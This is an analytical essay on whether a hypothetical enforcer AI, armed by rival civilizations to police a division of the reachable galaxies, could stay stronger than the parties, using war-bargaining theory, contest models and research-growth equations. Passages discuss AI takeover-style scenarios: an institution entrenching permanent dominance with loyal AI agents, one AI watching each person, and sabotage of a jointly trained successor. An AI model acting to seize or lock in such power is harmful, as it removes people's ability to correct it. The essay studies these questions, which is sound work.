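# Can an Enforcer AI Stay More Capable Than the Civilizations It Polices?

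## What would an enforcer AI uphold, and why does its lead matter?

An enforcer AI is a hypothetical AI system that rival groups would build and arm to uphold an agreement among themselves. Writers on the long-term future discuss the idea mostly in connection with space. The galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could one day reach contain vastly more matter and energy than the Solar System, and groups with different values may find it better to divide them than to fight over them. The literature on enforcer AIs is small, recent and speculative, and much of it is blog posts, but it builds on older theory about why states go to war.

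Four groups might agree to split the reachable galaxies equally, with each free to do as it likes in its own quarter provided that it leaves the rest alone. One wants to fill its galaxies with as many happy minds as they can support, another wants to leave most of its share as wilderness, a third wants to live under religious law, and the fourth has no plan beyond keeping its options open. An agreement like this, which divides resources among groups with different values and lets each govern its own share, is a settlement, and the groups are its parties. All four know that in a thousand years, or a million, one of them may have grown much stronger than the others, and that the agreement alone will not stop it from taking what it wants.

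Published scenarios already come close to this. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a future in which major powers such as the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. In another scenario, *AI 2040*, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI carries over into permanent property rights in space, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that nobody should accept that outcome by default. The objection applies beyond this scenario, because an enforcer would uphold whatever division the parties had made, fair or not.

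### Why a promise is not enough

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be some division that both would prefer to a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders still fail to agree on one, and found two explanations convincing. The two sides may conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so that neither knows what the other would accept. Or they may have all the information they need but be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain, which is called the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise not to. Repeated dealings might help traders trust each other, but they don't help the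 gunslingers, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

This problem is especially severe when one party expects to grow stronger. That party would gladly promise to remain content with its present share, since the promise might save it from attack while it is still weak. But even if the promise is sincere, everyone can foresee that the party will threaten war to get more once it is strong. The declining party therefore has a reason to strike early even if it never expects an invasion, because, in Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He gives the example of German leaders before 1914, who watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this logic made Berlin more willing to risk a world war, though he does not think it produced the First World War by itself.

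Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when the problem leads to war. Suppose that two parties, A and B, share a flow of benefits worth 1 in every period. A war gives the winner the whole flow from then on but destroys a fraction *d* of it. A would win a war today with probability *p* and, from the next period onwards, with the higher probability *p* + Δ. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) per period. If B waits, it must afterwards leave A at least (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), because A could get that much by fighting. When the parties care enough about the future, B does better to fight at once whenever

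Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

which means, roughly, whenever the growth in A's strength outweighs the damage that a war would do.

An invented example shows how this can wreck a deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything, and A's chance of victory will rise from 40 to 80 per cent. An even split gives each side 0.5 per period. A war today would give A an expected 0.32 and B an expected 0.48, so both prefer the split. After the shift, A can expect 0.64 from a war and will no longer settle for 0.5. That leaves B with at most 0.36, less than the 0.48 it could expect from attacking at the start. B therefore attacks at the start, and both sides do worse than under the even split.

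Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars over territory that is itself a source of strength. As long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the parties can keep redividing the territory without fighting, but bargaining can break down when the odds jump. Galaxies are this kind of territory, and a breakthrough in weapons or AI could well cause such a jump.

Fearon mentions one remedy that needs no enforcer. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, which removes its neighbours' reason to attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A technology cap, a rule against developing or using technology beyond a set level or of a set kind, would apply the same idea to inventions. But a promise to stop inventing is much harder to check than a transfer of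 territory, which is visible and hard to reverse secretly, so the remedy may bring back the need for an enforcer.

### An AI in the sheriff's place

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI could fill the vacancy. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one. The post credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, and describes two ways competition for control of the future might end. Advanced AI may let one actor outgrow all the others. If it doesn't, and nobody can be sure of winning, everyone has an interest in giving up military power in exchange for a guaranteed share.

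States have not done this because they could trust no one with the power to bind them. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, and the American states went further by jointly creating a federal government above themselves. But that precedent is only partly reassuring, because eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government, which was stronger than they were but not overwhelmingly so, needed four years of war to bring them back. According to the post, an AI in control of weapons could plausibly offer strong guarantees that it will follow a specific set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do.

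The deal is possible only if AI systems can construct it and the humans involved trust them. The post gives a fairly optimistic assessment of both conditions. Rival AI systems could inspect one another's internal workings, hold them in joint custody, or train a successor together, so that no side has to trust the enforcer without evidence. The post also warns that someone might sabotage the jointly trained successor in ways the others miss, and that every method of verification must itself be verified. But it argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative, which might be a war or a rival's decisive victory within months. They could also start with small agreements and build up to larger ones.

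Advanced AI systems may be able to bind themselves to a settlement without an outside enforcer. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways such systems might commit to a course of action and describes practical problems with them. A party that could credibly alter itself so that it would never break the settlement would need no policing. The case for an enforcer therefore depends on at least some parties not fully binding themselves in this way.

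A reader's comment under the post makes a serious objection that as the stakes rise, each actor may find the chance of losing everything intolerable and strike before any agreement exists. On this view, the argument still has to show that AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger of one actor taking everything. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* uses Fearon's theory and similarly finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, with the commitment problem as the larger cause. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. In Powell's terms, faster growth raises Δ, which favours war, while more destructive weapons raise *d*, which favours peace. Nobody in this exchange estimates either quantity, so the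 objection remains unresolved.

It is a doubt about whether the parties would ever reach a settlement. Suppose they do. *Freeing Thucydides* quickly concludes that, because the AI does not die and faces no external rivals, it could keep its monopoly on force in perpetuity. The post does not address what the parties might invent after they settle, and the enforcer's lead matters because of those possible inventions.

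### Narrow aims and great strength

An enforcer here is an AI system with enough power to detect and stop breaches of the settlement. It is goal-limited if its builders have made upholding the settlement its only aim. A goal-limited enforcer does not judge whether the second group should keep its wilderness or the third its religious law. It acts when one of them sends warships, or perhaps when one begins to build them.

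An enforcer AI that is "limited" has narrow goals, but it may still need to be a powerful system. A sheriff who cares only about murder must still be able to arrest the best shot in the county. The enforcer therefore needs a capability lead, which is the ratio of its effective strength to that of the parties it may have to stop. Effective strength combines technology, resources, information and position. An enforcer with poorer weapons might keep its lead by holding more territory or by seeing an attack coming years in advance, while a highly intelligent one with few resources might have no lead at all.

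Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that digital error correction and many redundant copies could preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years or more, and that checks among AI systems could probably prevent those goals from drifting. It separately argues that an institution that already has uncontested economic and military dominance could probably keep it, provided that the institution watches others closely enough to prevent three things: weapons of mass destruction, a competing institution of similar strength, and departures to uninhabited parts of space. Preventing a competitor is much harder under a settlement among growing civilizations, because each party is a potential competitor that the settlement has left free to develop.

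A power with no equal or superior is usually called a singleton, which Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, and that such a machine could act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions that the inhabitants would hardly notice.

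An enforcer with a narrow mandate belongs at that end of Bostrom's range. Unlike a ruler, which decides who gets what and can change its mind, the enforcer upholds an existing division and has no authority to revise it, however wise a revision might seem. But nobody can remove either of them by force, so Bostrom's main warning about singletons applies to the enforcer too. A badly governed state may fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to them or learn from their example, but none of these corrections is available under a bad singleton. The parties are betting that the mandate is right and that the enforcer will keep to it. A related proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), would place that bet separately in every settled star system.

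### The dilemma

With these pieces in place, the difficulty takes only a few steps to state.

1. The settlement is secure only while every party expects that a breach would fail.
2. The enforcer must therefore be able to detect and stop a breach by the strongest party, or by several parties acting together.
3. Parties that are free to govern their own shares will go on inventing, and some of their inventions will make them stronger or harder to watch.
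4. An enforcer that stays as it was on the day of the agreement will in time lose its lead.
5. So the enforcer must grow along with the parties, or something must hold the parties back, or the guarantee will lapse.

Bostrom anticipated the second way out, observing that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies essential to its own security. This is an obvious move for an ambitious ruler but an awkward one for an enforcer whose purpose is to leave the parties free, because restricting what they may invent reduces the autonomy that the settlement was meant to protect.

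Each step needs its own test before anyone accepts the conclusion. Step 2 leaves open how large the lead has to be, which depends on how many fewer resources it takes to defend a galaxy than to conquer one. Step 3 may stop being true if nothing important is left to invent. Growth, the first option in step 5, works only if the enforcer can out-research everyone else across enormous distances and keep the same aims. Holding the parties back works only if a cap can be enforced.

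The invented numbers from earlier suggest that even a very long guarantee, as in the third option, is not good enough if it eventually lapses. Suppose an enforcer protects the even split for a while and then loses its lead, after which A, by now the stronger, can claim its 0.64. When B decides whether to sign, it compares 0.5 per period until the lapse and 0.36 afterwards with the 0.48 it could expect from fighting today. B signs only if the time after the lapse makes up less than about a seventh of everything it cares about. A could offer better terms for the early years, but even if A gave up its entire share until the lapse, B would refuse once more than about 81 per cent of what it valued lay beyond that date. A party with short horizons might not mind, but the parties to a division of the galaxies are planning for billions of years. If they value those years even roughly equally, nearly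 everything they care about lies after any lapse in the first few million.

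## How large a lead does enforcement need?

Suppose one of the parties surrounds a star with an array of lasers. The array could push cargo ships towards the party's outlying colonies or burn a neighbour's colonies. An enforcer has to notice the array, work out what it is for and, if it is a weapon, destroy it or make it useless. Detection, recognition and defeat require different kinds of superiority, and an enforcer can be good at one and bad at another.

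Detection depends mostly on having sensors in the right places. A simple instrument orbiting the star will see the array long before a far more intelligent system in another galaxy does. Recognition depends much more on intelligence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* warns that an AI system may struggle to oversee a much more capable one, because it may not understand the other's intentions or the consequences of its actions. An enforcer in that position could ban all such arrays regardless of their purpose, but that would be a technology cap. Defeat depends on bringing enough force to the right place in time.

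Extra force adds little when an enforcer's main weakness is in detecting or recognising breaches. Suppose an enforcer detects 95 per cent of breaches, recognises 95 per cent of those it detects, and defeats 99 per cent of those it recognises. It would stop about 89 per cent of all breaches. Winning every fight would raise that only to about 90 per cent.

### What can stand in for intelligence

An enforcer less intelligent than the parties may still be able to match them by doing more computation before each decision. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much searching through possible moves during a game can substitute for training beforehand. The study used AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, and the game Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, a player with ten times as much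 training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A less well-trained player could therefore keep up by searching more, but only to a point, because the gains from extra search levelled off for each player.

In battle, numbers can make up for quality even more effectively. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, sets out the equations that Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. Let one side have *x* fighters, each of whom disables opponents at rate *a*, and the other *y* fighters with rate *b*. If everyone can fire at everyone, then

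d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*.

The quantity *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the first side wins if *ax*² is greater than *by*². An army twice as large can therefore beat opponents who are individually almost four times as effective. But this "square law" applies only if the larger side can concentrate its fire. Against hidden or scattered opponents, as in guerrilla war, an army's strength is only proportional to its size. An enforcer with ships around thousands of stars may outnumber its opponents but be unable to bring its ships together.

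*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a study by Rotte and Schmidt of what helped attackers win real battles from 1600 onwards. Good military intelligence raised an attacker's chance of victory by about 26 percentage points and surprise by about 14. Having more troops also helped, but technology had no statistically significant effect. This is encouraging for an enforcer with good information and mediocre weapons, but the armies usually had weapons of the same era, and the historians who scored the battles knew who had won, which may have biased their scores. The study is therefore very weak evidence about a fight between civilizations whose technologies are a thousand years apart.

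### Dominance by assumption

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with uncontested dominance could keep it, assuming the institution also wants to remain in power and can produce any number of loyal AI agents. These agents would do all the essential work, so nobody could bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could watch for that. In the extreme case, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person all the time.

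Forethought uses 2022 prices to estimate the cost of having an AI watch each person constantly. Eight A100 chips, a type then common in AI work, rented for about $10 an hour and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. That comes to about $88,000 a year for each person watched, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, which was roughly seven times the output of the world economy. The chips that existed could also run only a few million such watchers. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. After ten more years at those rates, a watcher would cost between $300 and $15,000 a year, and advanced AI might make the world much richer in the meantime. The paper concludes that even constant individual surveillance would eventually take only a small fraction of what the economy could produce.

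It also doubts that the institution would need to go so far. Three things might need controlling:

- **Military capability.** An opponent would have to build up defences on a scale that is hard to hide, or else destroy backup copies of the institution all over the world. The paper is least sure about cyberattacks, which might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.
- **Escape.** Anyone who left the institution's territory could build a rival civilization elsewhere. This danger would probably disappear once the institution controlled all the resources within reach.
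- **Possibly some ideas.** Human dictatorships censor because they depend on supporters who might change their minds. Loyal AI systems probably would not, so censorship would matter only if certain arguments or inventions could undermine them.

All of this assumes the initial lead. The institution can run so many watchers because it already dominates the economy, and the paper does not explain how it gained that position. An enforcer, however, would start among parties that held most of the resources, each with its own civilization in its own part of space, which is the situation the institution is supposed to prevent. If a party filled its galaxies with digital minds, giving each mind a watcher of equal size would take as much computing as the minds themselves.

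The paper makes an exception for alien civilizations, which might be as strong as the institution or stronger when they first meet. A party that has governed its own galaxies for a million years looks more like those aliens than like a population under surveillance. The argument shows how an enforcer might keep a lead it already has, but not that a settlement would give it one.

### From a lead to a chance of winning

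Economists who study conflict have a simple formula for turning relative strength into a chance of victory. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examines the version introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock. Applied to an enforcer, it becomes

*p* = *E*^*m* / (*E*^*m* + *P*^*m*).

Here *p* is the enforcer's chance of winning a single contest, *E* is its effective strength, and *P* is the effective strength of whoever it is fighting. The exponent *m* describes how decisive an advantage in strength is. When *m* is close to zero, the contest is almost a coin toss, and when *m* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. The two strengths affect the odds only through their ratio *E*/*P*, which is the capability lead *L*. The enforcer's odds of winning are *L*^*m* to 1.

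With a tenfold lead and *m* = 2, the enforcer's odds of winning a challenge are 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. Its chance of winning all of 100 independent challenges is only about 37 per cent, which is a poor guarantee for parties planning for billions of years.

The value *m* = 2 is only an illustration, and measured values vary widely. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on the board games Connect Four and Pentago, using training computation as the measure of resources. They found an exponent of 0.55 in both games and calculated one of about 1.3 from earlier results for Hex. Jones suggests an intuitive model for an exponent of 1, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computation then wins two times out of three,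 which is roughly what happened in Hex.

For actual warfare, Hwang estimated an exponent of 0.70 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 from 188 engagements in the Second World War. The table applies each value to the enforcer, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Source of the exponent | *m* | Chance of winning once with a tenfold lead | Chance of winning 100 times in a row | Lead needed for a 99% chance of winning 100 times in a row |
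|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 78% | practically nil | about 19 million |
| Seventeenth-century battles | 0.70 | 83% | practically nil | about 500,000 |
| Hex | 1.3 | 95% | under 1% | about 1,200 |
| Illustration | 2 | 99% | 37% | about 100 |
| Second World War | 3.42 | 99.96% | 96% | about 15 |

Enforcement might therefore need a lead of only fifteen, or one of more than a million. Part of this variation probably comes from what each study counted as strength. The seventeenth-century data record only the number of soldiers, while the wartime data record an estimated ratio of combat power. A measure that includes more of what wins battles should predict the winner more reliably. The capability lead is meant to include everything that matters, so the higher exponents may be the better guide. But nobody has measured *m* for a war between civilizations, and most battles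 are between sides much more evenly matched than ten to one.

The formula itself may also be wrong for space. Hirshleifer expects it to apply on a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. Where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted, he prefers a formula based on the difference between the two strengths:

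*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[*k*(*P* − *E*)]),

where *k* again describes how much strength matters. Under this formula, if both sides grow tenfold, the gap between them grows tenfold too and the enforcer becomes safer, although its lead as a ratio has not changed. Space has plenty of refuges and very slow news, so the difference formula deserves to be taken seriously.

Position can also change the required lead. Jia and Skaperdas describe a way to include it, which amounts to multiplying *E*^*m* by a constant that is above 1 when position favours the enforcer and below 1 when it favours the other side. Suppose that *m* = 2 and that, at equal strength, a defender wins nine times out of ten. To invade a party's home territory with a 99 per cent chance of success, the enforcer needs a lead of 30 instead of 10. To help a victim hold its ground with the same chance of success, it needs a lead of only about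 3.3. The settlement's wording could therefore change the required lead by a factor of nine, depending on whether the enforcer must repel invasions or enter a party's territory and dismantle its weapons.

### Fewer challenges

The figure of 37 per cent assumes that parties keep attacking an enforcer that nearly always wins, but most of them would presumably notice this and stop. Suppose that ten parties have equal shares and one of them considers seizing everything. If failure would cost it its whole share, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. With *m* = 2, a lead of three is enough to deter it. If failure would cost only a tenth of its share, the threshold falls to just over 1 per cent, and the enforcer needs a lead of about 9.5.

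Harsh penalties can therefore replace some of the enforcer's strength. They also make recognition errors much worse, because an enforcer that mistook a cargo system for a weapon would ruin an innocent party.

Hirshleifer offers another reason why a weaker side might not fight. In his difference model, though never in his ratio model, one side can give up while the other arms, if the prize matters much less to the side that gives up. In his example, the prize is worth 400 to one contestant and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of effort, while the second commits none and still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize. A goal-limited enforcer cares only about the settlement, so it may be unusually good at convincing others that it will fight for the settlement. This is only suggestive, because the model is about how much effort to spend on a contest and includes no punishment for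 losing.

If deterrence reduced the number of challenges from 100 to 5, the enforcer's chance of surviving them all, with a tenfold lead and *m* = 2, would rise from 37 to 95 per cent. But the remaining challenges would not be a random sample. They would come from parties that overestimated their own strength, knew something about their strength that the enforcer didn't, or cared far more about total victory than about the share they risked. A party can also wait for a good moment and study how earlier attempts failed. The enforcer would learn from those attempts too, and it isn't obvious who would learn more.

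### Whose strength counts?

So far the enforcer has faced one opponent at a time, with no third parties. Suppose instead that it holds 10 per cent of all effective strength and ten other parties hold 9 per cent each. The outcome then depends on how many parties defect together and what the others do. The next table takes *m* = 2 and assumes that allies can combine their strength perfectly. As before, the numbers are invented.

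| Parties defecting | Strength if the others help the enforcer | Enforcer's chance | Strength if the others stand aside | Enforcer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 to 9 | 99% | 10 to 9 | 55% |
| 2 | 82 to 18 | 95% | 10 to 18 | 24% |
| 3 | 73 to 27 | 88% | 10 to 27 | 12% |
| 5 | 55 to 45 | 60% | 10 to 45 | 5% |
| 6 | 46 to 54 | 42% | 10 to 54 | 3% |

With everyone else's help, the enforcer has a tenfold lead over a single defector. Without that help, the defector has nearly an even chance, and a victory for the enforcer might be almost as bad as a defeat. Under Lanchester's square law, with fighters of equal quality, an enforcer with 10 units that beat a defector with 9 would have only about 4.4 left. Each of the nine parties that had stood aside would then be about twice as strong as the enforcer. If all nine had helped, the winning side would have had 91 units against 9 and lost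 only about half a unit in total.

If the others' help matters so much, perhaps the parties could do without an enforcer. Jordan Stone (2026), in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, considers this option for a galaxy in which nobody may control more than a set amount of resources. Several civilizations would join forces to contain any other that exceeded the limit, since none of them wants to be dominated. In the illustration, the nine loyal parties would outweigh a single defector by 81 to 9 and win about 98.8 per cent of the time. Adding the enforcer's own forces raises that only to 99.0 per cent, but against five defectors it raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent.

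Stone nevertheless doubts that joint containment would last. A few civilizations might decide that the limit was foolish and pool their resources, and he expects this to happen often among billions of civilizations with different values. His worry is most convincing for the dangers he writes about, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A single small coalition could start it, and no army could undo the damage. A division of territory is less fragile. Three defectors would be a serious threat among ten parties but not among a billion equal ones, however often such coalitions form, unless they found a weapon that made numbers irrelevant.

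Large coalitions are the greater danger to a settlement. Hwang studied a similar problem in human groups where some members punish cheaters. When many punishers attack one cheater, they disable him faster and share the risk, so the danger to each falls roughly with the square of their number. The advantage disappears if the cheaters fight together just as well, but in Hwang's model, large groups keep it as long as cheaters are even slightly worse at acting together. He thinks they would be, because people who won't contribute to a common project are unlikely to cooperate in a fight.

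This may not carry over to civilizations. Five parties might cooperate very well in dividing up the other five. But without an enforcer, they would then have to trust one another to keep to the new division, which would put them in the same position as Fearon's gunslingers. This should make large conspiracies harder to form, unless the conspirators can build an enforcer of their own.

Joint containment also has a more ordinary weakness, because each loyal party would prefer the others to do the fighting. This is perhaps the best argument for having even a small enforcer. A small enforcer adds little force, but it is certain to turn up, so a party that joins it knows it won't be fighting alone. Stone also discusses Jacob Watts's proposal to separate monitoring from fighting. A monitoring system built into every civilization's infrastructure would delete information irrelevant to its task and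 raise the alarm about anything dangerous. The system itself would have little power. Force would still be used where needed, though Watts wants it used more fairly than he would expect from a centralized system. Stone thinks the idea is practical, given very advanced technology. It would help with detection and perhaps with recognition, but defeat would still depend on who answered the alarm.

An enforcer that could not count on anyone's help would have to be far larger. It would need half of all effective strength to have a tenfold lead over any one of ten equal parties while the others stood aside. To have the same lead over all ten together, it would need about 91 per cent, leaving each party with less than 1 per cent. If that strength had to come from matter and energy, the parties would have to give the enforcer most of the resources they had met to divide. An enforcer with much better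 technology could manage with a smaller share, but only while its technology stayed ahead.

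## Can the enforcer out-research parties that keep innovating?

Economists have an equation for how fast research adds to technology, and it gives a rough idea of what an enforcer would have to do to stay ahead. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, restates a version that he first proposed in 1995. (The board-game study was by a different Jones.) With a constant for the units, the equation is

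d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *R*^*λ* *A*^*φ*.

*A* is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is the rate at which it improves. *R* is research effort, which might be people, machines or computation, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* describes how well researchers work side by side. When *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, and when it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect later ones. A positive *φ* means earlier knowledge makes new research easier, while a negative *φ* means the easy discoveries have gone and each further improvement takes more work.

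Suppose the enforcer and the strongest party both follow this equation with the same constants, and neither learns from the other. Let *r* be the enforcer's research effort divided by the party's.

When *φ* is below 1, a head start fades. For a constant research effort, the solution of the equation is

*A*^(1 − *φ*) = *B*^(1 − *φ*) + (1 − *φ*) *δ* *R*^*λ* *t*,

where *B* is the level of technology at the start. The first term on the right never changes while the second keeps growing, so in the end the starting level hardly matters. The ratio of the enforcer's technology to the party's approaches

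*r*^(*λ*/(1 − *φ*)).

If the two sides do equal research, this is 1 and the lead disappears. The result is the same if both keep increasing their research, as long as *r* stays constant.

When *φ* is exactly 1, each side's technology grows by a steady percentage that depends on its research effort. The ratio between their technology levels stays constant if they do equal research, but otherwise keeps shifting in favor of the side doing more for as long as the difference lasts.

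When *φ* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and a leader pulls away from a rival that does equal research. The equation gives infinite technology at a finite date, so it must stop being accurate before then. A party that does more research can still overtake a leader with better technology. If *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 2, a tenfold lead in technology keeps the leader ahead of a rival with up to ten times the research. That limit falls to about three times the research if *φ* = 1.5.

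### How much technology does research buy?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

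Jones uses this work to estimate the equation's parameters. For the United States economy as a whole, he finds that 1 − *φ* is about 3 if *λ* = 1, which makes *φ* about −2. The exponent in the long-run ratio, *λ*/(1 − *φ*), is then one third. An enforcer that did ten times as much research as a party would eventually have only about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) the party's technology. To keep a tenfold lead in technology, it would have to do a thousand times as much research.

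At this value of *φ*, a head start could fade almost immediately relative to the billions of years the parties are planning for. In a hypothetical example, the enforcer begins with ten times the party's technology, and from then on the two do equal research. The party's research effort doubles every 20 years, as it always has. After about 130 years the enforcer's technology is only 2.2 times the party's, and after 200 years it is less than 1.3 times.

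But the exponent may be much higher in particular fields. For chips, Jones puts 1 − *φ* at about 0.2, again with *λ* = 1. This is roughly the growth rate of research effort (6 or 7 per cent a year) divided by that of transistor density (about 35 per cent). The exponent is then 5, so ten times the research would eventually yield 100,000 times the density. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the exponent for software at about 1.25, between the earlier value and the one for chips. It bases this estimate on previous work in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Ten times the research would then yield about 18 times the technology.

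Older studies disagree even about whether *φ* is below 1. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) includes a study of OECD countries with values between 0.84 and 1.19, and another study with a value of 1.44. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes a meta-analysis that found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a *φ* slightly below 1. The estimates depend heavily on what a study counts as an idea, because the number of patents may keep growing while each one adds less to productivity.

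The same survey reports fairly strong diminishing returns from adding more research effort at once, so *λ* is probably well below 1. This gives the enforcer more time to notice and respond to a crash programme. If *λ* is 0.4, the default value in *GATE*, a party that suddenly multiplied its research effort by ten would make discoveries only about 2.5 times as fast.

None of these figures measures military strength. A civilization with chips 100,000 times denser is not obviously 100,000 times stronger. The one-third figure is too broad, because it averages over a whole economy, including hairdressing and hospitals, while the balance between an enforcer and its opponents might depend on a few fast-moving fields. One third is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't safe to base a settlement on it.

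### When technology speeds up research

The calculations so far treat research effort as something separate from technology. This may be wrong for AI systems, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of software has the same effect as doubling the number of computers, *C*. Research effort is then *A* × *C*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(*φ* + *λ*).

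Leaders now pull away whenever *φ* + *λ* is above 1, or equivalently, whenever *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is above 1. Head starts still fade when this ratio is one third, but they grow at the value *GATE* uses for software.

Recent evidence from AI companies does not show whether the return to software research is above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. It cites one estimate that efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, and another that the staffs of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. If staff were the only input, the return would be between about 1.1 and 1.8. But the paper also counts the computation used for experiments and for running AI systems as researchers, and weights each input by how much companies spend on it. If total effort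 grew more than 3.5-fold a year, the return was below 1. Research that needs slow physical experiments might have even lower returns.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what accelerating growth would do to the balance between countries. When two countries both grow at the same steady percentage, their relative sizes don't change. But once AI can do all kinds of work, extra output can pay for extra labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate itself may keep rising. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. To illustrate the idea, it uses the formula

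*Y* = *S*/(1 − *kSt*),

where *Y* is a country's output, *S* is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. Under this formula a larger economy always grows faster than a smaller one, so the largest eventually produces nearly everything.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. According to the essay, the country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

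Under the same formula, whether the enforcer stays ahead depends on whether the parties trade with each other. Suppose the enforcer starts with 20 units of output and each of ten parties starts with 8. If the parties don't trade, each has grown to only about 13 by the time the enforcer's output approaches infinity. If they trade as one bloc with 80 units, the bloc's output approaches infinity first, when the enforcer has reached only about 27. Parties at peace would presumably trade. The enforcer could try to join in, but it would then depend on its opponents for part of its growth.

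The essay's central point is that a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A party could do the same under a settlement. An enforcer with a mandate to stop only invasions could not intervene, even as that growth left it unable to stop them.

The parties may expect this. In the essay's example, 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the other 25. People who expected this second split might prefer that nobody ever outgrew anyone, but the essay suggests that AI might let a bloc commit credibly to never splitting again. An enforcer would be one way to make such a commitment, but it would have to be stronger than the bloc.

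The essay takes the objection about copying most seriously. A leader has to discover new technologies, while those behind can buy, imitate or steal them. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Jones gives a similar warning about his equation, noting that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not come only from their own researchers' ideas. Copying would help an enforcer that had fallen behind, but it would also help the civilizations it polices catch up when it is ahead.

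Forethought also describes how a country could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that was briefly far ahead could claim most of the Solar System's resources and keep that advantage after others had caught up in technology. The parties could give their enforcer a similar advantage by granting it a large share of the resources from the beginning.

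### A fixed levy

The simplest way to keep the enforcer's resources growing with the parties' is a levy of, say, 20 per cent on everything they own or acquire. Out of 100 units of resources, the enforcer would have 20 and each of ten equal parties would have 8. The enforcer would have 2.5 times as much as any one party, but the ten together would have four times as much as the enforcer. These ratios hold if every party grows equally fast. But if one party grows until it holds half of what the levy leaves, it has 40 per cent of all resources to the enforcer's 20.

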